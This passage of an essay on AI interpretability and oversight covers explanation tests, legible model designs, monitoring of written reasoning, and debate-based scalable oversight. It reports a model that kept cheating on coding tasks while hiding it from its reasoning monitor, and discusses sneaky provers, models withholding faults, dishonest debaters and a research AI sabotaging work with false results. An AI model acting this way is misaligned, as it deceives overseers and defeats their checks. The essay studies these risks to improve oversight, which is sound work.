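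Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question. But sometimes a participant changed a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's answer.

### Planted errors and false claims

Barrett and colleagues proposed a second test, planting errors, but did not try it. Experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues measured something close to this in people, using answers that models had got wrong by themselves. Planting the errors would let an examiner choose how subtle they are and whether they concern the evidence, the reasoning or the model.

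Examiners can also compare explanations of true and false claims by asking the same AI system to write the best case it can for "the score tracks concealment" and for "the score does not track concealment". If assessors who see only one case are equally convinced by either, their conviction is not evidence that the claim is true. In the exam experiment, people given two-sided explanations saw both cases, which is a weaker test of persuasion but may be a better aid to judgement.

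### Intervening on the model

The remaining test is to change the supposed cause of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had AI agents do this for thousands of unexpected behaviours. For example, Google's Gemma 3 described the output of a short function incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts. When an agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. This is strong evidence that the names had caused the error.

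The agents also wrote explanations. Karvonen and colleagues found these "often compelling" but did not treat them as true, because many were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They scored predictions using only the measured effects of the edits.

None of three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, helped another model predict the effect of an edit. Their output usually included both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never how they were connected. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions named it as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but that success may not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

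*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by intervening on activations instead of prompts, and found that more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful. The sample was small, a language model judged plausibility, and there were human-written explanations for comparison. Plausibility may be a useful sign of faithfulness where people already know what a good explanation looks like.

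Interventions test whether an explanation is faithful, but they do not involve the assessor who reads it. To find out whether she has understood it, the researchers would have to ask her to predict the result of each intervention before they carried it out.

### What a test on another model leaves open

When a model predicts better after reading an explanation, the explanation must contain useful information, but a person may not be able to extract it. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved the accuracy of model judges by 15 to 31 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, a model judge made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. The model that writes the explanation and the model that judges it may also share concepts that people lack, so an explanation could pass this test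 even when a human assessor would not understand it.

A failed test on a model is not conclusive either. A human expert might be able to use an explanation that the model could not, or the model might already know too much for the explanation to help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) used models in place of the people in earlier experiments on AI advice. On one task, the models did so well without advice that it could improve their results only slightly, and the paper excluded that task from its main analysis.

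The assessor at the chemical plant could take the test herself. She would predict which faults the model would omit from 80 new reviews, read its explanation of its omissions, and then make predictions for another 80. If the explanation raised her accuracy from 60% to 80%, this test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To detect a gain of two percentage points, like the one Hong and Roth measured, just as reliably, she would need to make more than 9,000 predictions at each stage. A second assessor could read an equally polished explanation that the researchers knew to be false. If both assessors became equally confident but only the first made more accurate predictions, the plant's managers would know to rely on her predictions and ignore her confidence.

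Even a large improvement would apply only to omissions like those in the test. Mayne and colleagues point out that nobody knows how a model's faithfulness when it has no reason to mislead relates to its faithfulness when it has one. The assessor should therefore choose the reviews herself, include some where an honest explanation would count against the model, and keep the model from learning which ones she chose.

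## Requiring models that people can read, and what it costs

An assessor who can't rely on explanations of a model could ask the developer for a model that doesn't need them. A legible design lets people follow a model's computation or reasoning without a separate explanation made afterwards. The legibility penalty is the capability lost, or the extra computation needed, to make the model legible.

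The argument for requiring legible designs has four premises:

1. Nobody should deploy an AI system where mistakes are grave unless people understand the evidence that it is safe.
2. For an opaque model, that evidence depends on explanations made afterwards, which are unreliable.
3. Legible designs exist.
4. Their cost is bearable.

So developers should use legible designs wherever mistakes would be serious. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) defend something close to the demand for understanding, arguing that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability. But a good enough explanation produced after the model is built would also satisfy them, so the case for legible designs depends on how bad such explanations are and how much developers give up by using legible designs instead.

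### Rudin's case against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the best-known version of the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She reasons that an explanation can never be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

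An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but calculate them differently. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists imitated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal record.

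A simplified explanation can be inaccurate and still good enough for the decision, so her claim that explanations "must be wrong" proves less than it seems to. With a black box, though, nobody can say where the explanation is inaccurate.

Rudin's more surprising claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

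- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The rules are also easier to apply. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 answers on each COMPAS form, about 73% of the forms will contain an error.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

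share of mistakes + λ × number of rules

When the penalty for each rule (λ) is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list of rules is computationally hard, so interpretable models can take more effort to build than black boxes.

Rudin argues that accurate simple models exist because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team more than switching algorithms did, because it exposed errors in the data.

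She makes this argument mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and prior offences. People have already organised such data into human concepts before the model sees it. A language model has to form its own concepts from raw text, and nobody can list in advance which concepts it will need for every task.

Crime is also hard to predict, so even the best models make many mistakes and a crude model can match them. When a task benefits from a lot of detailed knowledge, the many models that do it well may all be complicated. For example, no short list of rules can write software nearly as well as a modern language model.

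Rudin also gives an example that uses images instead of tables. Her colleagues built classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as one bird's throat with another's, and add up the similarities. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. But naming birds is a single task with categories that people chose, so this result is only weak evidence about general-purpose models.

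### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck tries to give other kinds of input the advantage of a table. Koh and colleagues formalised the idea in 2020. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, such a model has two parts. One part, g, turns an input x into scores for concepts that people have named, and the other, f, predicts the answer from those scores:

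ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

At the chemical plant, g might score each revision of the control software for "alarm disabled", "sensor limit changed" and "valve opens early", and f might use the scores to decide whether to report a fault. An engineer could correct a score she disagreed with and see whether the decision changed. However, g is usually an ordinary neural network, so she could not see why it gave "alarm disabled" a low score.

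The scores may also carry information that their names don't mention. If g gives "alarm disabled" a score of 0.71 for some revisions and 0.72 for others, f can learn to treat the second decimal as a signal for something else. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes one form of it as

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's score for a concept, ĉ, then reveals more about the answer, y, than the true value of the concept, c, does.

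A model's concept scores can be accurate and still leak extra information about the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the answer. If a simple classifier predicts the answer better from the model's scores for those concepts than from their true values, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

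*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four bottleneck designs, from one training run each. The standard design scored 0.052 and the leakiest 0.108, where zero means no leakage. Another design scored 0.002, but it bypasses its own concepts and predicts the answer from the image. An assessor who saw only that score might wrongly trust the concept names. Leakage measures are also fairly new, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested theirs mainly on synthetic data in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*.

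The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, as the "hard" bottlenecks in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. This leaves much less room for hidden signals. But a strict bottleneck often loses accuracy. As the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it may discard relevant information that the chosen concepts don't cover.

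### Language models built to be read

A designer can instead let the model form its own concepts and limit how it combines them. In an ordinary language model, each number in one layer can affect many numbers in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

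The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. Across 20 tasks, these parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The part that closes quotations had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that record to the end of the quotation.

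Another model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure from the mechanism is good evidence of understanding.

The researchers chose mechanisms to study because they looked simple, though, and each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

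*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) limits the activations instead of the weights. At each layer, the model's activations must be a sum of a few directions from a very large fixed collection. A sparse autoencoder breaks down activations in a similar way after a model has been trained, but here the next step of the computation receives only that sum, so the model does use those directions. People still have to work out what each direction means.

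Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, named the concepts first. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how its software extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and used these to label over a trillion fragments of text. The company then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to recognise the concepts and use them to choose its words. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

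score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can see how much each named concept contributed, and can strengthen or suppress it. The table lists the drawbacks that each of the three designs has, according to its developers.

| Design | Size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few weights (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to use |
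| Few active directions (Mack and colleagues) | 1.3 billion weights | 8 to 14 times the training computation |
| Named concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion weights | Average test results within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation |

Steerling-8B seems to lose by far the least performance, but its figure combines the effects of its design and of less training. Guide Labs' claims have also become more modest. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) announced that they had reached this size "without sacrificing performance". Two months later, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) claimed performance "within range" of models trained on 2 to 7 times more data.

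Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, which is a fairer comparison. They conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed performance penalty that does not grow with scale. But the list of concepts stayed the same length at every size, so the module made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This handicapped the small models and may have made the penalty appear to shrink as models grew, which could hide a penalty that actually grows with scale. The researchers say their fitted curves are probably too steep.

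It is also unclear how much of Steerling-8B people can read. One of the company's measures is the share of each prediction that comes from concepts instead of the remainder, but this includes concepts that nobody has named, so a model could get a perfect score while relying mostly on those. An ordinary network before the concept module also determines which concepts are active. If the plant's model left a fault out of its report, the assessor might see that the concept "approved by a senior engineer" had contributed, but not how the network came to give it so much weight.

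### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

The inside of a model can stay opaque if people can check its answers. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried training a model to write solutions that a much weaker one could verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers, and repeated two steps:

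1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A large model, the prover, learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

Each new verifier also learns from the latest provers' solutions, so it becomes harder to fool. The researchers tested whether this helped people by giving them 45 seconds to judge each solution. As a prover trained only to get right answers, people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as before training and more often right.

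Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of such a model at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To try to avoid this loss, they leave the solver unchanged and train a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translations got 56.9% right. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

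A translation also only has to match the solver's answer, so it may not show how the solver reached it. This is acceptable for a mathematics problem, because a solution's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. A translation would help the plant's engineers check a fault that the model reports, but it wouldn't help with a fault that the model leaves out, because there would be no solution to check.

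The method also depends on how much weaker the verifier is than the prover. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose bad settings, but they suspect that a verifier may be too weak to check the work. People could be similarly unable to check a model whose concepts are far beyond their own.

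### Readable reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text makes a model readable to the extent that the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation between words, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them later. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read them too and look for signs of misconduct.

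Developers have a reason not to train a model against what the monitor finds, because this may teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose a developer penalises the plant's model whenever its reasoning mentions leaving out a fault. The model can avoid the penalty either by reporting the fault or by leaving it out without mentioning the omission. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model trained under such a penalty continued to cheat on programming tasks but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. That July, researchers from several AI companies and institutes called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

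Under this restraint, the developer can see evidence of misconduct in the text but can't use it directly as a training signal, and has to put up with rambling or embarrassing reasoning.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning to predict what matters about its behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A developer could therefore replace a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be as capable and easier to monitor, but it needs more computation for each answer, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax".

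In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. This may be, for example, because a more capable model solves more of a problem without writing anything down, or because its text has become a poorer guide to what it does. Whatever the cause, an assessor can't reuse a measurement from an earlier model. Weight-sparse models are built to be legible, whereas readable reasoning is a by-product of training, and the next round of training can weaken it.

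Readable reasoning also has the same limit as a natural language autoencoder's descriptions. A distinction that has no name may appear only as the nearest familiar phrase, or not at all.

### Proofs about a readable world

A proposal from 2024 divides the work differently. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
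- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model says

People have to understand the world model and the specification. An opaque system can search for the proof, and the proof can be too long for anyone to read, because a simple program can check each step. At the plant, the world model W could consist of equations for the tanks, valves and heaters, and the specification φ could require the pressure to stay below a limit. An AI system would write a revision π of the control software and prove

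if the plant behaves as W says, then φ holds whenever π is running

The manager would not need to know how the AI system produced the revision or whether the revision was meant to conceal anything, because a faulty revision would have no valid proof.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if W is right) + P(W is wrong)

If the proof limits the first term to one in a million but the engineers are only 99% sure of their equations, the total is still about 1%.

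Engineers can write good equations for a tank, but not for everything a general-purpose model might affect, including how people will respond to its advice. An AI system could write a richer world model for them, but they would have to read it. If it contained thousands of variables that matched nothing they knew, they could check its predictions but not tell what it left out. The specification would have the same problem because it has to refer to things in the world model. Somebody would have to show that a variable called "harm" represented actual harm, which is another correspondence claim.

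Sometimes people can use a coarse, conservative world model instead of a richer one. If engineers don't know exactly how fast a valve closes, they can require the proof to hold for every closing time between one and five seconds. People can read a model like this, and it remains sound as long as the real valve stays within that range. However, the verifier will reject some safe revisions, and if the ranges are wide enough, it might reject all of them.

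### What a readable model gives up

The main objection to legible designs is that they may remove the ability that makes a model useful. Suppose the plant's model finds faults that engineers miss because it draws a distinction they lack. A strict concept bottleneck would make it judge code by the engineers' concepts, so it would probably miss those faults too. With a leaky bottleneck, it would still find them, but its labels would be misleading. Unnamed concepts like those in Steerling-8B would keep the labels accurate, but the ability to find these faults would be in the part of the model that nobody can read.

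Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find it too. This is plausible when the pattern has a short description that nobody happened to know. She also accepts black boxes as tools for discovery, as long as people make the final decision with something they can read. Researchers used a network this way to teach doctors to tell male eyes from female eyes. But the best networks still do much better than those doctors did, so the networks apparently use some patterns that nobody has described.

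The objection is weaker against designs that don't fix the concepts in advance. A weight-sparse model could form a concept people lack, but its few connections would give people a better chance of working out what the concept does and perhaps naming it. But Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

The objection also doesn't apply when people can check an answer without following how the model found it. The plant's model can use any concept to find a fault if it also writes a test that sets off the alarm in a simulator, because the engineers can run the test. Being able to read the model matters most for claims that have no such test, such as the claim that the model does not conceal faults.

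Giving up capability can also make a system less safe. Suppose a manager must choose between an opaque reviewer that recognises 95 of every 100 dangerous faults and a legible one that recognises and reports 85. The opaque reviewer is the better choice if it withholds fewer than ten of the faults it recognises. But the manager can't count the withheld faults, which is why she wanted a legible reviewer.

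### Who would pay for it

A developer that pays for legibility competes with others that don't. Nobody has shown that the ratio Mack and colleagues estimate holds for much larger models, but if it did, a $100 million training run would cost $0.8 to $1.4 billion with their design, and the model would be no more capable. Even a developer that believed in legible designs might decide that it couldn't afford to adopt them alone.

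One reply is to use readable models only where the stakes are high. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that machine learning developed around low-stakes decisions, such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, and argues that high-stakes decisions need different treatment because even one error can be unacceptable. This approach suits the plant, which needs a reviewer for one kind of software and could pay extra for a readable one. It suits general-purpose models less well, because the developer trains one model for both essays and control software, and the stakes depend on how customers later use it. A model capable of serious harm can also cause it during training or testing, before it has any customers.

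Another reply is to bind every developer to the same rule, so that none is disadvantaged by complying. Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. It could remove COMPAS from the courts, but it would not restrict frontier language models, because no interpretable model matches them. The milder rule would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The plant's manager would then at least know how much accuracy she would give up by choosing an interpretable model. But Rudin also points out that companies profit from keeping models opaque. A developer therefore has little reason to try hard to build a good interpretable model for the comparison, so somebody independent should build it.

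A rule that required legible models even when they performed worse would have more effect. If developers had to use weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models. It might be tolerable with designs that need less computation, if it also covered developers in other countries, who would otherwise gain whatever advantage the regulated developers gave up.

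Regulators would also need to test whether people can read a model, since a developer could attach thousands of familiar names to a model that leaks. They could ask assessors to study the model and predict where it will fail, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. If the assessors predicted no better than people who had seen only the model's past answers, regulators should treat the model as a black box.

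## Whether understanding can be delegated to experts or to AI systems

An assessor who can't read a model, and can't learn its concepts in time, may be able to rely on somebody who understands it better. People do this whenever they take a doctor's advice or drive over a bridge. Whether she can rely on an AI system in the same way depends on what makes it reasonable to rely on a person.

### Relying on people who know more

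Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. Life is too short to collect all that evidence, so he relies on other people. He thinks this is rational if he has good reasons to believe that they have good reasons for their beliefs.

He thinks this can be rational even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not understand it. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of its knowledge.

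Hardwig concludes that a layperson can raise objections but has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. She may still refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert is lying, biased or protecting colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, because another expert can test the argument itself.

A layperson may trust one expert because another vouches for him, but someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence. Hardwig seems to go too far when he infers from this that the layperson's own reasons are not evidence for the claim at all. If an expert is more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false, her assertion is evidence for it. But the strength of that evidence depends on what she knows, and if she knows nothing, the endorsements of everyone who trusted her are worthless too.

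### Choosing between two experts

Suppose two consultants disagree about what the chemical plant's score means. The manager could study the question herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that this is unlikely to work when training gives the experts such an advantage. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence she could use to judge the consultants instead: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their qualifications and ratings, their interests, and their track records.

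A layperson comparing two consultants may not be able to evaluate their technical arguments, but she can notice that one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is good at debating.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. If expert X asserts a claim H, the odds in its favour change as they would with any other evidence. If expert Y then agrees, they increase by a further factor of

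P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, and H is false)

Suppose two experts, X and Y, are each nine times as likely to assert a true claim as a false one. Someone who is 50% confident in a claim should move to 90% after X asserts it, and to almost 99% if Y reached the same conclusion independently. If Y believes whatever X says, Y's agreement adds no evidence and she should stay at 90%. Goldman shows that this is also true when Y doesn't always follow X, as long as Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

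A novice can often check an expert's interests more easily than the expert's arguments. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The philosopher Guerrero asks what a layperson should do if every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from hers. A plant manager whose only experts work for the developer is in this position.

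Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that a novice can use them even if she doesn't know the right answers at first, because some answers become obvious later. In 2001 few people could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to look up and see. If somebody repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, a novice can recognise the expertise without sharing it.

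### Can an expert pass on understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson can gain understanding, and not only a conclusion, just by being told. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2008 that she cannot, because a teacher can only create conditions in which a student may come to understand. Alison Hills took a similar view in 2009. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy now knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

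Boyd replies in *Testifying Understanding* (2015) that some things are easy to understand. Someone who hears that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play as soon as she takes in the sentence. Other things are easy only for experts. A mathematician may understand a result as soon as a colleague states it, because she already grasps the connections it fits into.

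Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls the two sides pessimists and optimists. Some pessimists argue that understanding is an intellectual achievement and that merely accepting someone's word is not. Optimists deny both claims. Understanding can come without effort, as when a person comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it and understands what happened. Learning from an expert can take a lot of effort, because the listener has to interpret what the expert says and judge whether to believe it.

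Another pessimist argument is that understanding requires a feeling of things falling into place, which nobody can pass on by telling. Hazlett answers that nobody can pass on concepts by telling either, but people who already have the concepts can gain knowledge from what others tell them.

His answer helps the optimists but creates a problem for the assessor, because it means that even knowledge requires the listener to have the concepts. Suppose an expert tells her that the score tracks C, a concept she lacks. Hazlett distinguishes believing a claim from believing that a sentence is true, and the assessor can do only the second. In a similar example from Hardwig, an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, and he has no idea what either term means. The assessor could copy the expert's sentence into her report and defend the expert's credentials, but she could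 not say what would count against the claim.

### The intelligent customer and the Boeing 737 MAX

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, lets companies that run nuclear sites contract out work, but they must still understand it themselves. The regulator expects each company to be an "intelligent customer", with enough qualified staff of its own to know what work it needs and why, specify it, supervise the contractor and judge the result.

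At the chemical plant, an intelligent customer could hire interpretability researchers to study the score. At least one of its own employees would need to be able to tell a good study from a bad one, though not to do the study. The employee might ask, for instance, whether the researchers had used new data and intervened on the score. The rule works because a company can hire or train people who understand the contractor's field. It would be hard to follow if the contractor were an AI system using concepts that no job applicant had.

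The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked this kind of understanding when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to check an aircraft's compliance with the rules on its behalf, and it had delegated much of this work to Boeing employees. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. False sensor readings activated MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

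In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification plans independently. Some people at the FAA did know about MCAS, but separate groups had received the information in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see its significance.

A control engineer with a full description of MCAS could have seen the danger of relying on one sensor. The FAA needed somebody to assemble that description and ask the right questions. An AI delegate could cause the same failure by leaving something out of its report. It could also give a complete report that people could not understand, a failure that better paperwork would not fix.

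### The regress of trust

Suppose a powerful AI system studies the plant's model and reports that the score does track concealment. The manager would like to rely on this delegate, but she runs into a regress:

1. She needs evidence that the delegate is competent and honest.
2. Somebody has to understand that evidence.
3. If a person is to understand it, she has to judge a system that may itself use concepts people lack.
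4. If another AI system is to understand it, the manager needs evidence that this system is competent and honest, which takes her back to step 1.

With human experts, the regress usually stops early. The manager knows roughly what an engineering degree involves and why people lie, and she shares most of her concepts with any engineer she meets. She can't assume any of this carries over to an AI system.

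The regress can end if some person understands the evidence about the delegate, even if only the delegate understands the evidence about the score. For example, a patient can understand a surgeon's survival figures without understanding surgery. The manager needs similar evidence about the delegate, and researchers have proposed several ways to get it.

### A chain of slightly stronger delegates

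People could start with a model only slightly more capable than they are and check it thoroughly. That model could check a slightly stronger one, and so on. No checker would ever face a large gap, but errors would accumulate. If each check is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that ten checks in a row are all correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The calculation is too optimistic if a model might deliberately approve an untrustworthy successor, because every later check would then depend on a dishonest checker.

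*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, measured how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. It rated capability in Elo, the scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%. With that gap, the overseers succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden weakness in code. Oversight is easier when the gap is smaller, but a chain of models, each overseeing the next stronger one, then needs more models to cover the same range of capability.

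OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reported a better result, in an experiment on training rather than checking. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the weaker model's. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5, far above that of the weaker model. A strong model therefore need not inherit all the mistakes of a weak model that supervises it, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew the right answers.

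Even a reliable chain of models might not give people any understanding. If each model only reported whether its successor had passed, the manager would learn the verdict but not the reasons for it. An explanation might eventually reach her if each model instead explained its findings to the weaker model below it in terms that model could follow.

### A track record on tasks people can check

Goldman's eclipse example suggests testing the delegate on questions that people can't answer now but can answer later. The plant could ask it which software revisions will cause trouble, or how lowering the score will change the model's reports. Anyone can check such predictions when the results come in, without understanding how the delegate made them.

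Some safety questions become checkable too late. For the plant's neighbours, the equivalent of eclipse day would be a gas leak.

A track record is also better evidence of competence than of honesty. A delegate with something to hide would still have reason to be accurate whenever people could check. The human simulator in the vault example, which reports what people would believe, passes its tests in the same way. The manager could mix in questions to which she secretly knows the answer, so that the delegate can't tell which answers she will check. This would help only if the delegate couldn't recognise those questions, which becomes harder to ensure as the delegate becomes more capable.

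### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed setting two AI systems against each other, in the hope that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it. A debate about a software revision might go as follows:

1. One system claims that the revision is safe and gives its reasons.
2. The other attacks the reason it considers weakest.
3. The first defends that reason by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other attacks one of those.
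4. They continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge, such as whether a particular line closes a valve.

The judge in a debate can evaluate the last claim directly, whereas Goldman's novice has to assess the experts by their performance. If the debaters are good enough, the judge needs to check only that one claim in a very large argument.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler form of debate, in which AI systems argued over questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. But these judges lacked only a text, and the debaters could quote from it. Quotations would not supply a concept that an assessor may lack.

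### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness they had noticed when people tried the method. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but not which step to attack, so she will probably pick a sound step and lose.

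The judge can't solve this by siding with any debater who says an argument must have a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. She would have to either reject all long arguments or accept some false ones.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes the critic's task. One system, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't tell which estimate to dispute.

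In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without locating the error, but it could give the same 37% to a sound argument with 1,000 steps. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, assuming the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps hardly change the probability of its conclusion. An argument resting on several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a long chain of steps that must all hold is not. Nobody knows how many true claims about AI safety have a stable argument. The proof also assumes that the human judge is right about the smallest claims.

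### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving used debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They considered an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate and continues the training while the system is in use. Their argument has four main claims:

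- The system has become good at the debate game.
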